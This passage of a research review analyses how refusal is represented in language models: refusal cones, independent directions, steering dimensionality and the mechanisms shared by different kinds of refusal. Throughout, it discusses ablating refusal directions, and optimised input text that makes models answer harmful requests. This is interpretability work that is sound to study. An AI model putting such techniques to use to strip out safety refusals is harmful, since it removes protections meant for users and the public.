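Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the independent directions correspond to distinct mechanisms, mainly because the effects of ablating them accumulate. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of the independent directions together suppressed refusal more, and ablating four or more suppressed it more than ablating the difference-in-means direction did. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers did not produce a similar gain.

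However, a single mechanism could produce the same results. Suppose that later layers read only the first of two coordinates, and that the model becomes more likely to refuse as this coordinate grows. The directions

$$b_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1), \qquad b_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, -1)$$

are at right angles, and adding either one raises the first coordinate. Now take the activation $(4, 0)$. Ablating $b_1$ gives $(2, -2)$ and ablating $b_2$ gives $(2, 2)$, so each halves the refusal signal, and ablating both removes it entirely. Ablating $b_1$ also leaves the projection on $b_2$ at 2.8. Suppose also that most of the activation's length lies in other coordinates, and that later layers write their response along a third direction at right angles to both. Ablating either direction then hardly changes the cosine between the activation and the other one, so $b_1$ and $b_2$ are close to representationally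 independent as well. Yet there is only one mechanism, and it reads one number.

This account would also explain why large cones weaken. If five basis vectors share one underlying axis equally, ablating one of them removes only a fifth of the signal along that axis, while ablating a mixture near the middle of the cone removes most of it. Ablation would therefore fail first at the edges of the cone. Adding any of the five would still push the activation toward refusal, so inducing refusal would be easier than suppressing it. Wollschläger and colleagues observed both patterns. Cones and independent directions are therefore weak evidence against a single refusal axis, though these results don't prove that one exists.

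The example relies on later layers ignoring the second coordinate. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that real models ignore many directions. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the first-order change in the model's output scores for a small change in an activation. If $Jn = 0$, then

$$J(v + n) = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + n$ have the same effect to first order, even though they may point in quite different directions. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, adding random orthogonal vectors to a steering vector usually made a negligible difference to traits such as formality and politeness. Venkatesh and Kurapath did not test refusal, and most random vectors would have little effect on any given trait. But their argument shows why a low cosine between two steering vectors is compatible with their working in the same way.

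*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) provides more direct evidence on refusal. The researchers obtained three refusal vectors for each of two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, one by difference-in-means and two by different kinds of training. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. They then traced each vector's circuit, the subset of connections between the model's parts that carries most of the vector's steering effect. The circuits overlapped by about 90%, and one vector's circuit could carry most of another's effect, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

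Refusal vectors that look quite different can therefore work through largely the same mechanism. This may not be true of Wollschläger and colleagues' directions, because Cheng and colleagues did not choose their vectors to be representationally independent. Tracing the circuits of representationally independent directions would help test whether they correspond to separate mechanisms.

Another experiment gives some support to the idea that the directions act through separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues drew several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and, for each harmful request, kept whichever suppressed refusal best. They compared this with using a single direction to generate the same number of replies, with random variation in the wording. Using several directions worked better when there were few attempts, which suggests that different directions suit different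 requests, but the advantage disappeared with many attempts. Directions that act on one mechanism with different strengths might also produce some of this benefit, since the best strength could vary between requests.

### Does the model itself use these directions?

A direction can control refusal when researchers manipulate it, even if it plays no part in how the model normally refuses. Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether the model's input can affect the first of their independent directions. They searched for text that, when added to harmful requests, would both make the model answer and reduce the expression of this direction. The text they found reduced it, and the model answered 36% of the requests, a similar share to when they ablated the direction.

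Input text can therefore move activations along the direction, which rules out one way it could have been irrelevant. But text produced by an optimiser is unlike normal use. The search also directly rewarded getting the model to answer, so the drop along the direction may have accompanied the change in behaviour without causing it. Stronger evidence would show that, in ordinary text, the direction separates requests the model refuses from similar ones it answers, and that moving activations only within the range found in such text changes whether the model refuses.

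Since at least *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), researchers have worried that an intervention may work through a route that is dormant in normal operation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such routes hidden pathways.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often optimised interventions work through such pathways. They planted some in four language models without changing the models' behaviour on the test prompts, then trained interventions to change the models' choice between "he" and "she". When the planted pathways involved visibly abnormal neuron activity, 81–100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through them. Nothing in the optimisation favoured the model's normal mechanism.

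Unmodified models gave more reassuring results. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual neurons being active outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes in one set of experiments on singular and plural verbs depended on such activity. In those experiments, Liu and Chen had excluded the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. The search for additional refusal directions is similarly restricted, because each new direction must be independent of those already found. The later directions therefore deserve more suspicion than the first.

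A learned vector can also combine a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that changes outputs. Swapping the vector's value between inputs then makes the first direction appear to drive the second. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) report cases in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. By analogy, a refusal vector might combine one component that responds to criminal topics with another that makes refusal words more likely, even if the model doesn't normally link the two.

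A stronger effect is also not evidence that a direction is closer to what the model uses. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, copied parts of a model's internal state from one input to another. In one small Qwen model, copying a single learned direction changed the answer three times as much as copying the entire state. This can happen because the effects of orthogonal parts roughly add up. If the whole state has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the rest must contribute about −2. Training that rewards larger effects tends to select such parts. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by aiming for the natural effect instead. Wollschläger and colleagues' search also rewards stronger effects on refusal, so its directions are not necessarily closer to what the model uses when they outperform difference-in-means.

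Several refusal directions can also be found without this kind of search. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) used three standard methods to summarise the activation differences between harmful and harmless prompts, without optimising for an effect on refusal. They too found that distinct directions could give comparable control over refusals of harmful requests, though one direction was enough.

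Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. First, they optimised all their directions towards the same target replies, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. In OLMo 2 1B, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* linked more varied refusal openings in the training data to refusal signals spread over more directions, so a search with more varied targets might likewise find directions that this one missed. Second, they searched only for cones that start at the origin, and they cannot rule out that other parts of activation space also control refusal.

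## How many dimensions does refusal occupy?

Published answers range from one dimension to more than five. The models differ, which explains some of the disagreement, but researchers have also counted at least four different things:

- the fewest directions that are enough both to induce and to suppress refusal
- the dimension of the largest cone in which every direction controls refusal
- the number of directions one has to remove before the model stops refusing
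- the number of components that account for most of the variation in activations

These counts can disagree even for the same model. Suppose a model computes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and refuses whenever either is above 1. Harmless requests have activations at $(0, 0)$, requests about weapons at $(4, 0)$ and requests about fraud at $(0, 4)$. Adding 4 along $x_1$ makes the model refuse a harmless request, so one direction is enough to induce refusal. Suppressing refusal takes two directions, because the model still refuses some harmful requests after any single direction is ablated. Ablating $x_1$ leaves the fraud requests at $(0, 4)$, and ablating the difference in means, which points along $(1, 1)$, moves the weapons requests only to $(2, -2)$. This model therefore has no refusal cone of any size. But the harmful requests vary only along the line from $(4, 0)$ to $(0, 4)$, so one component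 accounts for all their variation.

Arditi and colleagues found that one direction is enough to control refusal, and Wollschläger and colleagues found concept cones of up to five dimensions. These findings are compatible. Every direction in a concept cone has to control refusal by itself, so a five-dimensional cone can exist only in a model where one direction is enough.

### Many coordinates, one direction

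A vector is a single direction even if many of its coordinates are non-zero. *Refusal Steering* computed a steering vector for political refusals in Qwen3-Next-80B, an open reasoning model, and found that the vector's ten largest coordinates held only 1.9% of its total magnitude. The paper presents this as evidence that refusal is spread over many dimensions "rather than concentrated in a single direction".

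That conclusion does not follow, because a single vector is one direction however many non-zero coordinates it has. The vector $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ has two, but rotating the space can turn it into $(1, 0, 0)$, which has one. The vectors $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ have only one non-zero coordinate each, but together they span a plane. In a large model, almost any direction has its magnitude spread over many coordinates. This model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, and the ten largest coordinates of a *random* vector in that space also hold about 1.9% of its magnitude, if magnitude means the sum of the absolute values. To learn whether political refusals take up more than one dimension, one would have to compute several vectors and check whether a single one could replace them all.

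The dimension of a refusal subspace can depend on how researchers construct it. *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of harmless requests that models refuse because of emotional wording, builds a refusal subspace from the SAE dictionary directions most similar to a refusal direction. The subspace's dimension depends on how many dictionary directions the researchers include. The refusal direction itself lies outside this subspace, so the researchers steer with its projection onto the subspace.

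### The smallest subspace that gives control

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang and colleagues define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that gives reliable control over a behaviour. Write $S(k)$ for the share of replies in which an intervention with $k$ dimensions succeeds. A behaviour has steering dimensionality $t$ if

$$S(k+1) \ge S(k) \ \text{ for } k < t, \qquad S(k) \approx S(t) \ \text{ for } k \ge t$$

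so control should improve, or at least not get worse, up to $t$ dimensions and then level off. Both conditions must hold for adding the directions and for ablating them. An intervention succeeds only if the reply shows the intended behaviour and is also coherent.

Wang and colleagues tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each kind of refusal, they computed the difference in activation for each of 200 contrast pairs and summarised these differences in three ways. K-means sorts the differences into $k$ groups and averages each group, so with one group it gives the difference in means. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the differences are longest overall. PCA does the same after subtracting the average difference.

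Subtracting the mean can change the first direction PCA finds. Suppose there are only two differences, $(3, 2, 4)$ and $(3, -2, 4)$. K-means with one group gives $(3, 0, 4)$, and the first SVD direction points the same way. PCA first subtracts $(3, 0, 4)$, which leaves $(0, 2, 0)$ and $(0, -2, 0)$. Its first direction is therefore $(0, 1, 0)$, at right angles to the difference in means. This may be why K-means and SVD effectively controlled safety refusals in Llama 3.1 8B while PCA did not. In Qwen2.5 3B, all three methods worked.

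One dimension was enough for refusals of harmful requests in both models. Adding one direction made the models refuse harmless queries nearly as often as adding several did, and ablating one direction suppressed refusals of harmful queries, even when the prompt told the model to decline them. Each test condition had only 50 queries, with three sampled replies to each, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from extra dimensions.

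Only the ablation half of the test can show that refusal needs more than one dimension. In the additive half, Wang and colleagues chose the coefficients on a validation set and used the same ones for every test query, so the model receives one fixed vector whatever the size of the subspace. A larger subspace only provides more vectors to choose from.

### Refusal on instruction

Models also refuse when someone tells them to. Wang and colleagues instructed the models to decline every request, including harmless ones such as a question about how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Five dimensions did not give reliable control over this kind of refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablation had little effect. In Qwen2.5 3B, it changed whether the model refused but also made many replies incoherent. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal on instruction has a much richer geometry than safety refusal.

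The incoherent replies make the scores hard to interpret. In Qwen2.5 3B, ablating three or five dimensions of either kind of subspace, including the one for safety refusals, damaged replies. Suppose that ablating one direction stops 90% of refusals and leaves every reply coherent, while ablating five stops all refusals but makes 40% of replies incoherent. The score falls from 90% to 60%, although the model refuses less. A falling score may therefore mean only that the extra directions carry something the model needs to write coherently.

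A more serious problem is that Wang and colleagues built the two contrasts differently. For safety refusals, they compared harmful prompts with harmless ones at the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies. For refusal on instruction, they attached either a refusing or a helpful reply to harmless queries, then compared activations at the last token of the reply. By then the refusal is already in the text, so the contrast may capture what a finished refusal looks like and miss what leads a model to refuse. This contrast also omits the instruction to refuse, which was present in the tests.

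The results in Llama 3.1 8B support this suspicion. The five-dimensional subspace from the reply contrast failed in all four ablation tests, including one on plain harmful queries with no added instruction. A single direction from the prompt contrast was enough to suppress refusals of those plain queries. The subspace's failure on instructed refusals is therefore only weak evidence that those refusals need more than five dimensions.

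The definition refers to the smallest subspace of any kind, but an experiment can try only the subspaces its methods produce. Finding one direction that works therefore shows that the answer is one, but even if five fail, a better-chosen direction might still work alone. A fairer test would compare the same harmless queries with and without the instruction to refuse, at the last token of the prompt.

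Wang and colleagues have better evidence for the narrower claim that safety refusal and refusal on instruction depend at least partly on different directions, however many each uses. Ablating the safety subspace did little to suppress refusal on instruction.

### Several directions in Qwen3

Winninger studied how many directions one has to remove before Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning before replying, stop refusing. Searching for a cone takes a lot of computation because every step runs the whole model forwards and backwards. Winninger instead adapted the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), an existing algorithm that needs only one set of recorded activations.

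RFM fits a function $f$ that predicts whether an activation comes from a harmful or a harmless prompt, based on its distance from the training activations. At each training activation $x_i$, it calculates the gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$, which points in the direction where the prediction changes fastest. It then combines the gradients into a matrix, the average gradient outer product (AGOP):

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

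The next round uses $M$ to measure distance, so that differences along the important directions count for more. After a few rounds, the eigenvectors of $M$ are the candidate refusal directions, ranked by their eigenvalues.

A linear probe gives only one direction because its gradient is the same everywhere. In RFM, $f$ can curve. Suppose its gradient is $(2, 1)$ at half of the activations and $(2, -1)$ at the other half. Then

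$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the eigenvectors are the two axes, with eigenvalues of 4 and 1. Winninger starts the algorithm from the direction of a linear probe together with the main directions in which the activations vary. With the probe's direction alone, $f$ would depend on nothing else, every gradient would lie along that direction, and a second one could never appear. By Winninger's estimate, RFM takes seconds on a powerful laptop, compared with hours for the cone search.

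The evidence for several dimensions comes from comparing models of different sizes. In the 1.7B and 4B models, removing one direction suppressed much of the refusal. In the 8B and 14B models, it left most refusals in place, whether the direction came from RFM or difference-in-means. Removing three or five RFM directions had a much larger effect on the 8B model than removing one, while removing random directions had no effect. Winninger suggests that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions.

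Model size alone cannot explain the difference, because one direction was enough in Llama 3.1 8B, which is about as large as Qwen3 8B. Arditi and colleagues also found that one direction was enough in models with up to 72 billion parameters. The Qwen3 models are newer, and they reason before they reply. Winninger took the directions from the end of the prompt, before the reasoning starts. If the reasoning also affects whether a model refuses, those directions may miss part of what causes the refusal.

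Removing several directions can also compensate for a poor estimate of one. As with the cones, directions that each overlap with a single refusal axis remove more of the signal together than any does alone. In Qwen3 8B, the cone search, which optimises for control, also left most refusals in place when it used one direction. This is some evidence against a poor estimate being the explanation, but Winninger ran that search with the model's reasoning turned off.

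The extra directions are also much weaker than the first. Removing the second to fifth without the first had far less effect. Adding them rarely induced refusal, and the second soon turned the replies into nonsense. These results show that the usual single directions are not enough to suppress refusal in Qwen3 8B. However, they do not show that refusal has three or five dimensions under Wang and colleagues' definition, which requires the ability to both induce and suppress it.

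The number of directions for Qwen3 14B is not yet known. Removing even five left most refusals in place, and it lowered the model's score on MMLU for reasons that Winninger could not explain. The counts for the other models depend on the threshold for suppression. If refusal counts as suppressed when the model gives harmful answers to more than half of the test requests, the 8B model needs three directions, but a stricter threshold could require more. The two models that judged the replies agreed on only 84% of them.

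### Counting components of variance

Researchers can also count dimensions without intervening on the model, by measuring how its activations vary. SVD gives a list of components with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, whose squares measure how much variation each component accounts for. The effective rank is the smallest number of components that together account for a chosen share $\tau$:

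$$k = \min\left\{ r : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i} \sigma_i^2} \ge \tau \right\}$$

The stable rank, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$, needs no threshold. With singular values of 10, 3, 3 and 1, the stable rank is 1.19, while the effective rank is 1 at a threshold of 80%, 2 at 90% and 3 at 99%.

The answer depends even more on which variation one measures. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, measured how safety fine-tuning shifted activations in Llama 3.1 8B. With supervised training, the effective rank of the shift was 1 in the first ten layers and peaked around layer 20. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* measured the activations themselves and found that it took more components to explain 80% of the variance for wrongly refused harmless requests than for refused harmful ones. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* subtracted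 the average harmless activation from each harmful prompt's activation in OLMo 2 1B and found stable ranks of about 1 to 3.

Those low stable ranks partly reflect the subtraction. All the resulting differences share a common part, the difference in means, which dominates the stable rank if it is long. Suppose it has length 10, and individual prompts scatter around it with a variance of 1 in each of 100 other directions. The stable rank is $(100 + 100)/100 = 2$. If one removes the common part first, the same activations need 80 components to account for 80% of the remaining variance.

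None of these numbers measures how many directions control refusal. A component may account for a lot of variation because the prompts cover many topics, and one that accounts for little may determine whether the model refuses. Pan and colleagues found that the first component of the shift predicted refusals well in later layers, and that other components orthogonal to it were also predictive.

The number of components may also depend on how developers write their training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* gives a reason. When a model trains on a refusal, the error on the first token pushes the last layer's activation towards the output vector for that token. If every refusal begins with "I", every example pushes in nearly the same direction. For the first tokens alone, the stable rank is

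$$\frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$. It is 1 if all refusals begin the same way and 16 if there are 16 equally common openings.

To test this, the study fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 chemistry questions, varying the number of different first tokens in the refusals from 1 to 16. Greater variety raised the stable rank of the activations and made ablating a single direction less effective. The evidence so far comes from one small model, but if the result holds in larger ones, refusal has no fixed number of dimensions, and two models that refuse the same requests could differ in that number because they learned different wording.

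### Is refusal non-linear?

All the counts so far use flat subspaces. Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) argued in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* that refusal is non-linear and so no flat subspace describes it properly. They recorded last-token activations for harmful and harmless prompts in six small Llama 3.2, Qwen2 and Bloom models. They then reduced the activations' dimensionality with PCA, which is linear, and with t-SNE and UMAP, which are non-linear and may stretch or bend the space to try to keep neighbouring points together.

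Hildebrandt and colleagues scored the reduced activations with the generalised discrimination value (GDV), which is based on the average distance within groups minus the average distance between them. A GDV of 0 means the groups overlap completely, and −1 already means very strong separation. At the best layer of each model, PCA scored between −0.40 and −0.51, t-SNE between −0.60 and −0.73, and UMAP between −0.65 and −0.89. They took the better separation with t-SNE and UMAP as evidence that refusal is non-linear.

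However, the scores compare the reduction methods, not the original activations. Two groups can overlap in a PCA plot even if a flat boundary separates them perfectly in the full space, while t-SNE and UMAP can make groups look more separate than they are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) analyses this problem mathematically for t-SNE and cites evidence that both methods often misrepresent neighbourhoods and clusters. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) likewise cautions that the relative positions and sizes of clusters need not match the original space. These distortions can affect the GDV because it depends on distances within and between clusters.

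The plots also compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, regardless of whether the model refused. In Qwen2 0.5B, PCA separated the groups best in the first layer, which suggests that much of the separation came from wording. Hildebrandt and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their results cannot show what controls refusal.

Such plots are still useful for forming hypotheses. In one layer of Qwen2 1.5B, the harmful prompts split into several smaller clusters, which might correspond to different kinds of harm. Researchers could check this by labelling the prompts and measuring distances in the full space. To test for non-linearity, they could train a linear classifier and a more flexible one on the same activations and compare them on prompts from new datasets.

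Winninger makes a similar argument using classifiers. Linear probes on Qwen3 8B were nearly perfect on a narrow, mostly English set of prompts but did much worse on a varied multilingual set, where Llama Guard 3 beat them. But Llama Guard 3 is a separate language model that takes the text itself as input, so its advantage may come from information that the probed activations lack.

Even clear evidence that refusal is non-linear would not show how many dimensions it occupies. For example, a model might refuse whenever the projection of its activations onto one direction exceeds a threshold. Its response would be non-linear, but refusal would still be one-dimensional.

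The table lists the published counts with the methods and models behind them.

| What the count measures | Source | Method | Models | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest dimensions that induce and suppress refusal of harmful requests | Wang and colleagues | K-means, PCA and SVD, then addition and ablation | Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 |
| The same for refusal on instruction | Wang and colleagues | The same, with a contrast between replies | Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | Not found with up to 5 |
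| Largest cone in which every direction controls refusal | Wollschläger and colleagues | Gradient search, then tests of 256 sampled directions | Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families | Up to 5, with some weak directions in the larger cones |
| Directions to remove before the model answers most harmful requests | Winninger | RFM, then ablation | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B | 1 in the two smallest, 3 in the 8B model, not reached with 5 in the 14B model |
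| Components for 80% of the variance in activations | *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* | PCA | Llama 3.1 8B | More for wrongly refused harmless requests than for refused harmful ones |
| Effective rank of the shift from supervised safety fine-tuning | Pan and colleagues | SVD | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 in the first ten layers, with a peak around layer 20 |
| Stable rank of harmful activations minus the harmless average | *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* | SVD | OLMo 2 1B | About 1 to 3 |

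## Do refusals for different reasons share one subspace?

Chat models also decline harmless requests, such as those that call for something the model can't do, concern something that doesn't exist, or leave out information the model needs. Most of the refusal directions that researchers have studied come from harmful requests, so they might not apply to these other refusals. Directions for different kinds of refusal partly overlap, and adding any of them can make a model refuse. The overlap may reflect a shared mechanism, but the choice of comparison prompts can also produce it.

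### Eleven sets of prompts

Joad and colleagues compared 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline. Six sets concern safety or content policy, from hate speech to professional advice a model isn't qualified to give. Two ask for things a text model can't do or treat it as a person, two contain incomplete or ambiguous requests, and one targets over-refusal. For each set, the researchers computed a difference in means from 32 of its prompts and 32 benign ones.

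In Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions for two different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were nearly the same (0.92), while those for incomplete requests and over-refusal were almost orthogonal (−0.06). Sampling noise can't explain the low values, because directions from different samples of the same category had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96. The 11 directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for missing capabilities and underspecified requests.

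The cosines also depend on the benign prompts, because ten of the 11 directions are computed by subtracting the same benign average, which can raise the cosines between them. Suppose two sets of prompts have average activations of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If the benign average is at the origin, the two directions are at right angles. If it is at $(-1, -1)$, they become $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, with a cosine of 0.8. A moderate cosine may therefore reflect something unusual about the benign prompts rather than a shared tendency to refuse.

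### Adding and removing the directions

Joad and colleagues added each direction to the models' activations on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma 2 9B refuse at least 92% of both kinds. They conclude that the directions act like a single control knob that raises refusals of harmful and benign requests together.

That agreement is weaker evidence than the results at a tenth of that strength, because the directions' effects can hardly differ once a model refuses nearly everything. At the lower strength, Gemma refused 89–97% of the harmful prompts and 20–29% of the benign ones, whichever direction was used. At three-tenths of the original strength, the effects diverged. Gemma refused 38% of benign prompts with several of the non-safety directions, but 82% with the direction for professional advice.

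A shared mechanism could still produce these differences. If every direction works through one axis, a direction with a cosine of 0.5 to that axis has to be twice as long to have the same effect. But the axis can't simply be the general safety direction. The direction for incomplete requests has a cosine of only 0.13 with the safety direction, so adding it at full strength moves activations along the safety direction about an eighth as far as adding the safety direction itself does. Adding the safety direction at a tenth of full strength left refusals of benign prompts at 25%, whereas adding the direction for incomplete requests at full strength raised them to about 90%, so most of the latter's effect must come from a component outside the safety direction.

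The directions also changed the reasons the model gave for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model replied that it didn't understand if it was steered along the direction for incomplete requests. It said that it was an AI and not capable of stealing if it was steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person. The table shows results for seven of the sets in Gemma 2 9B. The third column covers 25 harmful prompts per direction, and the last covers 47 prompts per set, all of which Gemma refused before the intervention.

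| Set of prompts | Cosine with general safety direction | Most common reason given after adding the set's direction | Refusals left after ablating a safety direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1 | safety (100%) | 11% |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | safety (88%) | 0% |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | safety (100%) | 6% |
| Ambiguous | 0.31 | inability (92%) | 45% |
| Unsupported tasks | 0.30 | inability (100%) | 45% |
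| Treating the model as a person | 0.23 | inability (100%) | 45% |
| Incomplete | 0.13 | lack of information (76%) | 34% |

The link between direction and reason was weaker in the other two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. When either was steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, the most common reason given was safety.

To check that the model's stated reasons for refusing didn't just follow the topic of the prompts, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts used to derive a direction, keeping the topic but inviting a different kind of refusal. When safety prompts were rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering along the resulting directions raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewrites of safety prompts had no such effect, and three rewrites of other prompts into safety prompts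 had small effects. The comparison was with the unsteered model, not the model steered along the original direction, so it only partly isolates the effect of the rewriting.

The main evidence for separate mechanisms comes from ablating a safety direction. The ablation removed most safety refusals in Gemma, but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on most non-safety sets in all three models. The exceptions were incomplete requests, where the rate was 0.11 in Llama and 0.15 in Qwen. The test prompts were selected using Gemma's refusals, so there are no baseline refusal rates for Llama and Qwen.

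Some of the remaining refusals may not need a refusal mechanism. If a user asks for a translation but forgets to include the text, even a model that had never learned to refuse would ask for it. The WildGuard classifier that Joad and colleagues used tends to count such replies as refusals. The result therefore shows that the safety direction doesn't control these replies, but it doesn't show that a second refusal mechanism does.

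Joad and colleagues also report that one direction from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed 70–87% of refusals, which they take as evidence of a shared component. Their detailed results are less clear. When they drew prompts equally from all 11 sets, the direction suppressed an average of only 35–46% of refusals over five random draws. The 70–87% figures match the best results from other ways of choosing prompts, and in Qwen those prompts came from a single dataset.

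### Shared and specific latents

To find out what the directions have in common, Joad and colleagues used SAEs to break down the activation just before the reply. They scored each latent by how much more often it was active on prompts that the model rightly refused than on benign prompts that it answered:

$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{refused}) - f_j(\text{answered})$$

Here $f_j$ is the share of prompts on which latent $j$ is above zero. A latent that is active on 45 of 50 refused prompts and 5 of 50 answered ones scores $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. The score does not depend on how strongly the latent is active. Like a difference in means, it also reflects any differences between the two groups of prompts besides refusal.

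Adding the average direction of the ten highest-scoring latents made Gemma and Llama refuse more, while random sets of latents had much weaker effects. This suggests that the scores identify latents that can affect refusal.

Joad and colleagues then listed the 1,000 highest-scoring latents for each of the 11 sets. Of the 16,384 latents in each layer's SAE, between 878 and 893 appeared in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. Eleven random lists of that size would share practically none. They conclude that refusal has a shared core and a tail of latents specific to a style or subject. The tail includes latents for demands to predict the future exactly, for audio transcription and for harassment.

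These numbers may overstate the size of the core. The scores use a single token position, where few latents are active on any one prompt. If fewer than 1,000 latents scored above zero, latents tied at zero would fill the rest of each list, and sorting software might add the same ones to every list. Counting only latents with clearly positive scores would avoid this problem.

The descriptions of individual latents give some further support for a shared core. GPT-4 described each latent based on the 20 prompts that activated it most. It linked latent 550 to harmful public messages when the prompts came from all the datasets, but to unsupported media formats when they were only about missing capabilities. Joad and colleagues think such latents have several meanings. A simpler explanation is that the latent responds to any request the model is about to refuse, and GPT-4 described the topic of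 the examples.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared two kinds of refusal using more closely matched prompts. They built 213 groups of four questions. In one of their examples, all four questions ask how to find a phone number:

| Reason for refusing | Refused question | Matched control |
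|---|---|---|
| The model can't know | A character from a novel | The Library of Congress |
| Answering would be unsafe | A named person in the user's apartment building | The building's management office |

Son and colleagues kept a group only if all six models refused the first two questions and answered the controls. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, each in its released version and a version further trained on both kinds of refusal.

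At each layer, they subtracted each control's activation from that of its refused counterpart and averaged the differences to get a knowledge direction $d_K$ and a safety direction $d_S$. Each control shares its counterpart's topic and most of its wording, so the directions should mostly reflect what triggers the refusal, as with Itai and colleagues' matched pairs.

The two directions were most similar between a quarter and halfway through the network, where their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79. Two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, gave similar results. However, the controls may have created some of this similarity. Son and colleagues' instructions for writing both kinds of control favoured public institutions and official contacts. In the phone-number example, both controls replace a named individual with an institution. Part of the shared direction may therefore distinguish individuals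 from institutions.

### How two directions can share most of their length and still differ

Son and colleagues split each direction into a common part and a residual. They scaled both directions to length one and defined the common direction as the one halfway between them:

$$\hat{d}_{\text{common}} = \frac{\hat{d}_K + \hat{d}_S}{\lVert \hat{d}_K + \hat{d}_S \rVert}$$

For example, let $\hat{d}_K = (12, 5)/13$ and $\hat{d}_S = (12, -5)/13$. Their cosine is $(144 - 25)/169 = 0.70$, and the common direction is $(1, 0)$. Each vector has a common part of length $12/13 = 0.92$ and a residual of length $5/13 = 0.38$. The two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths sum to 1, rather than the lengths themselves. Most of each vector lies along the common direction, but the residuals point in opposite directions, so a later layer that reads only the second coordinate could tell the two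 kinds of refusal apart.

Two directions with a cosine of $c$ have a common part of length $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ and residuals of length $\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$. The lengths that Son and colleagues report, 0.92 to 0.95 for the common part and 0.32 to 0.39 for the residual, follow from the cosines, so they add no further evidence. Even two directions at right angles have a common part of length 0.71.

### Why transfer is stronger in one direction

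Son and colleagues also trained a probe to tell safety refusals from their controls and tested it on knowledge refusals. Its accuracy was 0.80 to 0.86, about as high as on the safety questions. A probe trained on knowledge refusals reached only 0.58 to 0.63 on safety refusals, where guessing would give 0.5. The researchers suggest that safety refusals depend more on the shared component, while knowledge refusals depend more on features of their own.

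A single shared axis could produce the same asymmetry if knowledge refusals lie further along it than safety refusals. Suppose all the controls sit at 0 on that axis, safety refusals at 4 and knowledge refusals at 10. A probe trained on the safety questions would have its cut-off at 2, which also sorts the knowledge questions perfectly. A probe trained on the knowledge questions would have its cut-off at 5 and classify every safety refusal as a control. This explanation fits the finding that knowledge refusals were easier to separate from their controls than safety refusals were. Measuring transfer with the AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, would help to test it.

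Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit, then specify," meaning that a model first commits to refusing through a shared mechanism and then specifies the reason in later layers. To test this, they took the knowledge residual from the final layer and projected $d_K$ and $d_S$ from every layer onto it. Both projections stayed near zero for most of the network and diverged only in the last layers. The results were similar when they used residuals from other layers.

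In the final layer, the common direction made words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely. The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". In an example, adding the residuals also changed the reason the model gave for refusing, from missing information to safety or the reverse.

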